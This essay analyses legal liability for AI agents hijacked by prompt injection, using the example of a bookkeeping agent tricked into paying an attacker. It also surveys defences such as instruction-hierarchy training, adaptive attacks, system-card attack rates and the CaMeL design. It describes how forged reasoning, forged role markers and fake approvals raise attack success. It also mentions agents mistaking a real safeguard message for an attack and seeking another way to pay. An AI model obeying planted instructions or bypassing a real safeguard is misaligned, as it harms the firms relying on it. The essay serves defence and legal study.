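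Even if an agent's lapses are random, they still breach a standard of conduct. An employer would not keep a clerk who paid one in five obviously fraudulent requests just because the lapses were unpredictable. If an AI agent pays in 20% of reruns and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends the same email five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being paid at least once.

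## Who answers when the attacker cannot be found?

Suppose the attacker in the bookkeeping case opened the receiving account under a false name, moved the €40,000 abroad the same afternoon and left no trail for the police. The attacker still owes the money, but the firm can recover it only from someone it can sue. In practice the loss will fall on the deployer, the developer or the firm itself.

The three views of the AI agent differ most on whether these parties should pay. If the agent is the attacker's instrument, nobody else took part in the theft, and the firm needs a separate reason to make another company pay. If the agent is a confused deputy, that reason is usually the deployer's decision to let strangers' emails trigger payments. If it is an actor comparable to an employee, the deployer might have to pay for its mistakes even after taking every sensible precaution.

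### The user

The victim bears a loss unless the law gives a reason to shift it to someone else. The firm has lost €40,000, and its contract with the deployer may limit how much it can recover, because business software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at a sum such as a year's fees. The bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Courts do not enforce every such term. In England, for example, a company that uses its own standard terms to limit its liability may have to show that the limit is reasonable.

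In version (b) of the payment, the firm could have to pay twice. If it really owed the supplier €40,000, paying an impostor does not normally cancel the debt. A US appeals court considered a similar case in 2018, in which one car dealer had sold twenty Ford Explorers to another. A hacker got into the seller's email and sent the buyer false bank details, and the buyer paid the hacker more than $700,000. The court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been better able to prevent the fraud by taking ordinary care.

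On that test the firm looks fairly innocent, since the accounts manager made a routine request and never saw the planted email. If the firm had switched off an approval step to save time, it would look less innocent, and a court could reduce the damages it receives to reflect its carelessness.

The firm could also become a defendant. If the planted email had asked for customer records, the customers would probably sue the firm they had trusted with their data, and the firm would have to try to recover the cost from the deployer.

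### The deployer, and crimes it should have expected

The firm's most obvious claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, is negligence. The firm would have to prove that the deployer owed it a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The lack of reasonable care may be easy to prove. In the earlier example, a phone call costing €5 would have avoided an expected loss of €20, so not making the call was careless.

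Causation is harder to establish because the attacker's crime came between the deployer's carelessness and the loss. In civil law too, a free, deliberate and informed act by a third party usually breaks the chain of causation. An important exception applies when the crime was the very risk the defendant should have guarded against.

The English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948) shows why. A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and took jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), by contrast, vandals started a fire in an empty cinema, and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there, and the House of Lords held it not liable. American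 courts apply a similar exception.

The deployer is much closer to the decorator. It took on the job of sending the firm's money to the right people, and security agencies had warned about planted instructions. It would have a better argument if it had required approval for every new account and the attacker had got past that check with a technique nobody had seen before.

Another difficulty is that the firm has lost only money. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, but they make an exception where the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's affairs. A service that pays a client's bills has probably done so. Many American courts would tell the firm to rely on its contract instead.

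A regulator can also treat a company's failure to prevent an attack as the company's own wrong. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, settled a case against the clothing company Guess. A visitor to the company's online shop had used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. The Commission alleged that Guess had told customers it kept their data encrypted and secure, yet had not taken reasonable steps against a well-known attack. Guess admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to set up a security programme with regular outside audits.

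This settlement is a warning to deployers that advertise secure payments, but it would not get the €40,000 back. The Commission's case rested on what Guess had promised, and the settlement compensated no one. SQL injection also had a reliable fix, whereas prompt injection has none inside the model. A deployer could cite this difference to excuse the model's mistake, but it hardly excuses connecting the model to a bank account without an approval step.

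### Who pays the attacker's share

Suppose a court finds that the attacker was 70% responsible for the loss, the deployer 20% and the firm 10%. If each defendant pays only its own share, the firm recovers €8,000 from the deployer. If the deployer must also cover the missing attacker's share, the firm recovers €36,000.

American states differ on whether a negligent defendant must also pay the attacker's share of the damages. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportioning liability, which courts often consult, says the defendant should pay it when their fault was failing to protect someone from the specific crime that happened. Otherwise, a guard who slept through a burglary could leave the burglar liable for most of the loss. For a firm that cannot find its attacker, this rule may matter more than whether the AI agent was a tool or an actor.

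Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sees this as a rejection of the idea that an AI system's independence breaks the chain of human accountability, but notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers.

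AB 316 probably does little for the victim of a hijacked AI agent. The deployer would blame the attacker rather than the agent's autonomy, and the law still allows defendants to argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law would help the victim more if the deployer claimed that the agent had made its own decision.

### The developer, and defective products

The developer may never have dealt with the firm, which makes it difficult for the firm to sue the developer in negligence for lost money. The developer can also point out that it warned deployers about prompt injection and that this deployer chose to give the model a payment tool. The deployer could try to recover money from the developer if their contract allows it.

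Under product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm it causes, however careful the maker was. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that the EU has had common rules on this since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and they generally may not make their versions stricter or more lenient.

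The directive treats software as a product. A deployer that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, so it could be liable. The model's developer could also be liable if the model is a defective component. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take cybersecurity requirements into account when assessing this.

Under article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the defect also caused the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness, so the rule would cover a hijacker's crime. The manufacturer also could not easily use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, because prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022.

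These rules would help the firm, but only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. ActuIA stresses that it does not cover lost money. If a planted email caused a home assistant to erase a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the company that sold the assistant. The firm must instead rely on national contract and negligence law to recover its €40,000.

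The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued that people don't call a product innovative when it causes harm, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes in a house.

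American product liability usually excludes purely financial losses too. Many states also expect a claimant who alleges a bad design to describe a reasonable alternative. That would be hard to do for the model, since no known design removes the weakness completely, although a more resistant model might count. It is easier for the bookkeeping service, which could have held payments to new accounts until a person approved them. Even a defective-product claim therefore tends to fall on the deployer.

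### If the AI agent were an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing over her cottages and kept the proceeds. The solicitors neither knew about the fraud nor gained from it, but they were liable because the clerk had been doing the kind of work they employed him to do.

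Suppose the deployer has thoroughly tested the bookkeeping service's approval step, and it is sound. The hijacked agent asks the accounts manager to approve a new account, falsely writing that it has confirmed the details with the supplier, and the manager approves the payment. If the agent is a tool, the firm must show that the service was defective or that somebody was careless, which it may be unable to do. The firm doesn't need that proof if the agent counts as an employee, because the deployer is then liable for the agent's false statement, just as the solicitors were liable for their clerk.

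Comparing the agent to an employee does not always favour the victim. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and in version (a) a careful clerk would also have paid. The firm would then have to prove that the deployer itself was careless, for example because its software did not record that the message apparently from the manager came from the mailbox. In version (b), paying without checking the new account falls below a clerk's standard, so the deployer would be liable. In version (c), the written note makes the failure look worse, but the firm would not need to know whether it reflects the model's real reasoning, because an employer answers for a careless clerk and often for a dishonest one. In version (d), the forged invoice would probably make the deployer liable too, since preparing invoices is the agent's job.

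Courts do not currently treat software as an employee, so this is mainly an argument about what the law should be. Diamantis supports it by pointing to control and benefit, and another reason is that the deployer can spread the occasional loss across all its clients. Slabe objects to the criminal version because precautions make no difference, and that objection applies here too. Over time, though, a careless deployer should face more claims.

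### Whose employee it would be

Deployers and users might each say that the AI agent was working for the other. Courts have dealt with this problem when one employer lends a worker to another. In a 1946 House of Lords case, a harbour authority in Liverpool had hired out a crane and its driver to a company that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract said that the driver was the loading company's servant, but the judges held the harbour authority liable because the company could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

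The firm is in much the same position as the loading company, because the firm says which bills to pay while the deployer decides how the agent reads emails and makes payments. The answer might change if the firm wrote the agent's standing instructions and set its permissions. Since 2005, English courts have accepted that two employers can both be liable for the same worker.

A deployer might argue that this borrowed-servant rule extends to the attacker, because the attacker controlled the agent when it paid. That argument seems weak, since the harbour authority agreed to let someone else use its driver, whereas nobody lent the agent to the attacker. The agent is more like a clerk who follows a forged order while still working for the employer.

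An employer can also escape liability when an employee leaves the job to do something unrelated. A delivery driver who takes a short detour for lunch is still at work, but one who drives to another city to see a friend is on what lawyers call a "frolic". Yao applies this idea to AI agents. If the record shows a chain of steps from the user's goal to the harmful act, the agent was still carrying out the user's task, even if it used a method the user never approved. If there is no such chain, the agent was on a frolic, and Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

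In version (b), the chain exists, because the user asked the agent to pay suppliers and it thought it was paying one. Yao would ask who controlled the method, and could hold the developer or deployer liable for allowing a large payment without confirmation. A bare order to send money to a stranger is unrelated to the firm's invoices, so it looks more like a frolic. But the comparison is strained, since a driver on a frolic is pursuing their own purpose, while a hijacked agent may mistake the stranger's order for part of its job. Holding the developer strictly liable would also be odd if the deployer could easily have blocked the payment.

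### What agency law adds

Under agency law, a person who has someone else act for them, the principal, is bound by what that someone does with actual authority, which the principal gave them, or apparent authority, which the principal led an outsider to believe they had. The attacker cannot rely on apparent authority, because the attacker knew that nobody at the firm had approved the payment. An honest outsider might be able to rely on it. For example, if the shop that sold the forty coffee machines had known nothing about the planted text, it could argue that the office had presented the agent as its buyer.

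Yao describes a dispute of this kind without an attacker. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks that a general request to arrange meetings should not authorise a commitment of that size. The organisers could best reply that they had no way of knowing how narrow the request was.

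Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying these rules directly to software, because human agents respond to incentives and penalties, whereas an AI agent is a program. They would use agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to meet it. They also find that computer scientists have neglected two of a human agent's central duties, to be loyal to the principal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train models with both in mind.

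A duty of loyalty fits hijacking well, but a specification for engineers does not determine who bears the loss when a system fails to meet it. Courts may be able to decide that without comparing the system to an employee. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misled a passenger about a discounted fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

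### Proving that a hijack happened

A person who sues normally has to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The firm can easily prove that the money left its account. To recover in negligence, it must also prove that the deployer's carelessness caused the payment, and a planted email in the mailbox would be its best evidence. A deployer that wants to shift some of the blame to an unknown attacker will usually have to prove that the attacker existed.

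Both sides could have a motive to lie. An accounts manager could order a payment to a friend's account and blame a hacker. A deployer whose agent simply malfunctioned could blame an odd sentence in somebody's email. This is an old problem in computer crime. In 2003 an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that had disrupted a Texas port's computers. He said someone else had used a hidden program to take over his machine. Investigators found no trace of one, but he said it could have deleted itself. Caffrey only had to leave the jury in reasonable doubt, whereas in a civil case the same story would have to be more likely than not.

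An indirect prompt injection is harder to fake without leaving traces, because the instruction has to reach the model as text. The payment order should appear in the user part of the stream if the accounts manager gave it, or in tool output if a stranger planted it in an email. The firm's mail server should also hold its own copy of any such email, with a record of where it came from.

Investigators could also replay the payment many times, as Jia and colleagues did with their recorded runs, first with the suspicious text and then without it. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the agent makes the payment with the text present, and p₀ the share without it. If the text never prevents a payment, the probability that it caused the one that happened is

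(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the agent pays in 60% of runs with the text and 15% without it, the result is 75%, which would be enough in a civil case. If it pays equally often either way, the result is zero and the claim of hijacking looks false. The test works only if the deployer has kept the same version of the model and its settings.

A replay can show that an email caused a payment but not who wrote the email. A dishonest accounts manager could send such an email from an anonymous address, and the agent would be hijacked just the same. Investigators would then need ordinary evidence, such as who received the money and who knew which supplier to imitate.

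Most of the records belong to the deployer, which may be the defendant. Yao wants whoever controls the logging to keep records of prompts, tool calls and approvals that nobody can alter unnoticed. If records are missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing material would have hurt the party responsible for keeping it, or make that party disprove the claim. Yao prefers such records to evidence from inside the model, because methods for reading a model's internal states are not yet reliable enough for a trial. In a hijacking, the records would often settle the main facts without that evidence.

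### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in the largest recent theft involving a company's own AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Either way, Binance's customers had little prospect of suing the thieves.

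The attackers posed as recruiters and, during a fake job interview in September, got a software engineer to download an infected assignment onto a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they logged in to one colleague's computer with credentials stolen from the other and launched the theft (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*).

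Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne describes a planted instruction. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have been able to instruct the tool as that employee. On the published facts, this looks more like the case of the thief with a stolen password than an indirect prompt injection.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the other steps relied on familiar methods, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and that none of them required a model. He adds that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He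 does not suggest that this happened at Binance, but such silence can delay evidence about how an attack started.

Binance owned the tool, employed the engineers and held the customers' money, so customers did not have to work out which of several companies to blame. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, Binance promised to cover all losses from its emergency fund and its own money. Customers could therefore be repaid without a court deciding whether the AI tool was an instrument or an actor.

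## What each view requires of the model

Repaying a victim doesn't stop the next planted email, but the developer can change how a model responds to it. What the developer should change depends partly on whether one sees a hijacked agent as an instrument or an actor.

If the agent is the attacker's instrument, the attacker is to blame for the harm, but the developer should still make the agent hard to hijack and tell customers how well it resists attacks. If the agent is a confused deputy, the developer should help the model keep track of where each piece of text came from, and should never present the model as the only safeguard. If the agent is an actor, the developer should train it to act as an honest clerk would, by weighing the source of a request, refusing clearly wrong requests no matter who makes them, stopping to ask when requests conflict, and telling the user what happened.

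### Training a model to rank its instructions

Much of the work on these duties goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They had noticed that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the deployer's standing instructions, and they compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They addressed it by training the model itself to rank text by role, with tool output at the bottom.

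A model that ignored every instruction below the top rank would be useless. For example, a chatbot deployed to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. Wallace and colleagues therefore called a lower-ranked instruction "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and "misaligned" if it contradicts them or is unrelated to them.

To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces. They put the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant misleading instructions in search results and rewarded it when the first model followed them. The first model then learned to answer as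 it would have without the planted text.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, this way improved its robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Explaining the ranking in the system message, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page or in tool output as misaligned, so they trained the model never to follow one. This simplification matters for the bookkeeping agent. They said the simplification needed refining, that powerful attacks would probably still work, and that it was an open question whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes tasks.

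Later work has added ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method for five levels that penalises severe violations more heavily. Models also pick up a ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this data now includes many conversations in which a model obeyed the system part almost without exception.

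### How hard the model is to misuse

On the instrument view, a model's attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that work, is what counts. The reason an attack worked matters only to the engineers who have to fix it. But the rate also depends on the attacker's skill.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that a weak test can make a defence look more effective than it is. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which repeatedly revise their attacks based on how the defended model responds. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90%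 of the time.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate filter | 71% |
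| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence sound, even when it fails to break it. They still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

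Ye and colleagues suggest why good scores collapse like this. A model may resist a planted instruction because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, or because the instruction resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to a new attack. In one of their tests, an ordinary planted instruction to upload a secret file worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the attack worked 56% to 70% of the time on all of them.

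Developers have since built stronger attackers of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find attacks, which OpenAI then used in training GPT-5.6. This is close to what Nasr and colleagues had recommended. In earlier research on image recognition, only training that kept producing new attacks as the model learned gave real robustness. An early version of GPT-Red found a fake-reasoning attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. According to The Hacker News (2026), it works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

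People may also no longer be the best attackers. OpenAI recreated part of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and IT Brief UK reports that the GPT-Red system succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Such a system makes thorough testing cheaper for developers, though a criminal with a similar one would presumably benefit too.

### What the system cards report

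A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model, with the results of its safety tests. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a summary by SuperAlign, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from another summary, *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The GPT-6 figures are derived from the scores that 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

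| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a desktop, one attempt, no added safeguards | About 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect attacks | 2.94% |
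| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | Indirect attacks | 4.20% |

The rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the companies. The same model can be nearly immune in one setting and weak in another, as Opus 4.6 was. Luna's rate seems to have risen between versions, unless OpenAI changed the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.05% comes from attacks by the system OpenAI used to train it. A fairer test would use an attacker the model hadn't been trained against. The relevant figures for the bookkeeping service are those for indirect attacks, because the attacker writes to the mailbox and never prompts the model as a user.

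Anthropic's results have also improved. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. These models include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has broken.

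Developers can therefore meet the duty to publish, and to a large extent they do. They can only partly meet the duty to make misuse hard, since no developer has reduced the rate of misuse to zero in every setting.

### One attempt and a thousand

A low rate per attempt offers limited comfort if attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

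1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.5%, roughly the rate of the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance passes 50% after 139 attempts. If the developer cuts p to 0.05%, the chance after 1,000 attempts is still about 39%.

Repeated attempts are probably not independent, though. About 18% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 as a desktop agent without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but according to SuperAlign the actual chance was nearly 80%. With safeguards, it was still above 50%.

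The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If half of all bookkeeping agents never fall for a planted email and the other half fall for 1% of them, the average is again 0.5%. But if one agent chosen at random receives 1,000 emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about half, because more attempts make no difference against an agent that never falls for them. For a given average, such variation between agents always lowers the chance of at least one success.

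Attackers raise the chance by learning from their failures, as the adaptive attacks on the 12 defences showed, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. They can also practise on the same model through their own account and send the firm only the email that worked. The firm's records would then show one attempt, so the number of attempts would be a poor measure of the danger.

### Keeping track of where text came from

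Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file because a file name didn't record whose permission applied to it. The equivalent precaution for a language model is to label every piece of text with its source and make the model take that source into account. Role markers provide the labels, and hierarchy training is meant to make the model act on them. But the models Ye and colleagues tested inferred the speaker mainly from the style of the text, so this requirement is only partly met.

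Better training also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* explains that the model has learned to give more influence to text with a privileged marker. If the software around the model mistakenly puts a stranger's email in the system part, a well-trained model may follow its instructions more readily than a badly trained one. Attackers have also forged role markers inside tool output to make it look more privileged. The developer therefore has to specify exactly how software should label text, as well as train the model to respect the labels.

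Wallace and colleagues suggested going beyond markers by encoding each token's rank in the numbers that represent it inside the model. A planted sentence would then have a low rank even if it sounded like the accounts manager. But the model might not use this information. Dong and colleagues found that models obeyed injections that their hidden states registered.

The other half of the deputy's duty is much easier, because it concerns what the developer tells its customers. Wallace and colleagues presented their training as a complement to other safeguards, such as asking users to approve certain actions. A developer breaks this duty if it presents one impressive score as if it described the whole system. In the October results, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injection. A deployer who saw only the higher score might reasonably but wrongly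 conclude that the model could be trusted alone with a bank account.

### What the published rules ask of the model

Anthropic and OpenAI's rules for their models come closest to a clerk's code of conduct. Both treat an instruction in tool output as information rather than an order. Anthropic's constitution adds that Claude should judge how far to trust the source. It can reasonably rely on a well-established programming tool, for example, but should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions since 2025, gives instructions in tool output no authority unless a user or deployer grants them some, for instance by telling the model to follow the instructions in a particular file.

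OpenAI's wording focuses on who holds authority, as a security engineer would. Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgment, much like an employer's instructions to an experienced clerk. Under both, the bookkeeping agent should ignore an email that simply orders it to send €40,000.

Neither rule settles version (b), where the email says that a supplier has changed banks. An agent that treats this as information may still act on it and pay into the new account. This kind of fraud works by supplying false information, so the agent also needs to doubt what it reads. The constitution says that if another AI agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved it, and should check consequential approvals against other evidence. An agent that did the same with email would check a message claiming that the manager had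 already agreed. Forged permission of this kind worked very well in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments.

Refusing plain wrongs should be easier, because the answer does not depend on who is asking. A model that won't forge an invoice for its user should also refuse a stranger it mistakes for the user. In practice, though, mistaking the source can weaken refusals, because a model that takes a stranger's argument for its own conclusion may treat the question as already settled. Ye and colleagues gave models 313 harmful requests. The models complied at most 4% of the time with the raw requests and standard jailbreaks, but the GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time when forged reasoning was attached.

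Newer models do not always refuse harmful requests more reliably. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

The constitution says that stopping to ask a person can greatly delay a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working in the meantime. It also says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. A payment to an account the firm has never used fits that description, since the money may be impossible to recover.

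Hierarchy training in its original form conflicts with the duty to tell the user what happened, because it teaches the model to answer as if it had never seen a planted instruction. The model will pay the week's invoices and say nothing about the email that contained it. A clerk who did the same would protect this week's money but leave everyone else unaware that someone was trying to steal it. Developers could fix this by rewarding the model for both ignoring the instruction and reporting it. The report would be most reliable when the attack fails, because an attacker who succeeds can usually make the agent keep quiet. But a firm still needs to hear about failed attempts if the attacker is going to try again.

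### When the duties conflict

An agent that never pays anyone has an attack success rate of zero. A developer judged only on this rate could lower it by making the model refuse more, so the developer should also publish how often the model refuses or questions legitimate requests.

False alarms can greatly outnumber frauds when fraud is rare. Suppose again that one request in 2,000 to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent, and that the agent wrongly questions 2% of the genuine ones. The accounts manager will see about 40 false alarms for every fraud, and may start approving them without reading. Nasr and colleagues found the same trade-off in filters, which could not catch many successful injections without also blocking a lot of harmless text, because those injections looked so ordinary.

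An agent can also be suspicious of the wrong thing. 鲍 reports OpenAI's observation that its newer models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injections. If the deployer's software returns a message that a payment is over the limit, the message arrives as tool output, just as a planted email would. An agent that dismissed it as an attack and looked for another way to pay would be bypassing a real safeguard.

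An agent that acts on its own suspicions makes decisions its user never delegated to it. It might decide that the accounts manager's message is a forgery and refuse to pay the staff, or cancel a supplier's contract because an invoice looks odd. A clerk who doubts an invoice is normally expected to set it aside and ask someone, and would need much more authority to cancel the contract. The same limit seems right for an AI agent. Suspicion should be enough for it to hold a payment, ask a question or report what it saw, but not to take new action against anyone. Askell and Carlsmith also tend to prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than do anything more drastic.

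Holding a payment can do harm. A genuine supplier that has changed banks may stop deliveries if its invoice waits three weeks in a queue that nobody reads.

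## What each view requires of the deployer

Since no model reliably ignores planted instructions, much depends on what the deployer lets a hijacked agent do.

On the instrument view, the AI agent is a dangerous tool that an outsider might seize, and its deployer has a duty to keep it secure. British gun owners must store their guns securely, as far as is reasonably practicable, even though a thief who steals one is responsible for firing it. A deployer should similarly keep strangers' text away from the agent where it can, disconnect tools the agent no longer uses and be able to cut off its access to the bank within minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the bookkeeping agent has to read strangers' emails to do its job, whereas a gun can stay locked up until its owner needs it.

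On the confused-deputy view, the deployer should grant only the authority a task needs and tie it to a particular request. The bookkeeping agent, for example, should receive permission only to pay this week's suppliers once, rather than a standing licence like the one Tymshare's compiler had.

On the actor view, the deployer should supervise the agent as an employer supervises an accounts clerk. Most companies limit what one clerk can pay, require a second signature for anything larger and keep records that someone else checks, so that they do not rely only on the clerk's honesty and alertness.

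A payment limit would serve all three purposes. The views differ more about what the deployer should do after a safeguard works. If the software blocks an agent's payment to an unknown account, a deployer who thinks only about permissions could do nothing further, because the permissions worked. A deployer who sees the agent as an employer sees a clerk would want to know why it tried to make the payment and what else it had written that week.

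### Losing privileges by reading

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can email the firm but cannot use its bank account, so an agent reading the stranger's email should not be able to use the account either.

Under this rule, the bookkeeping agent could sort the mail and draft a list of payments, but it could not send the payments. The accounts manager, or a separate program that never reads the emails, would have to send them. The agent's privileges would also have to stay low for as long as the email remained in the stream. The deployer's software would have to start a new stream to restore them.

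The rule does not depend on anyone recognising a suspicious email, which is a great advantage. However, The Record reports that David C had cited a solution, apparently this one, whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under a strict version of the rule, the firm would still be doing much of the work it bought the service to do.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the emails

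CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is meant to keep more of the agent's usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that cannot. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. For the bookkeeping agent, the steps would be as follows.

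1. The privileged model reads the accounts manager's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the week's mail, extracts the amount and account number from each invoice, matches the invoice to an order and pays it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails as variables, and the privileged model never sees what they contain.
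3. When the program needs a detail from an email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format, such as a number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. If the program calculates one value from others, the new value inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags and then allows or denies the call.

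The privileged model writes the plan before any email is opened, so an email cannot add a step to it. In version (d) of the payment, for example, the plan has no step for forging an invoice, so no invoice is forged.

However, the plan includes a step for paying invoices, which an attacker can misuse without changing the plan. In version (b), the quarantined model reads the supplier's supposed new account number and returns it, as the program specifies. Unless the policy in step 5 blocks the payment, the interpreter pays €40,000 to the attacker. A good policy would reject the number because its tag shows that it came from an email, and would accept only numbers from the firm's own supplier records.

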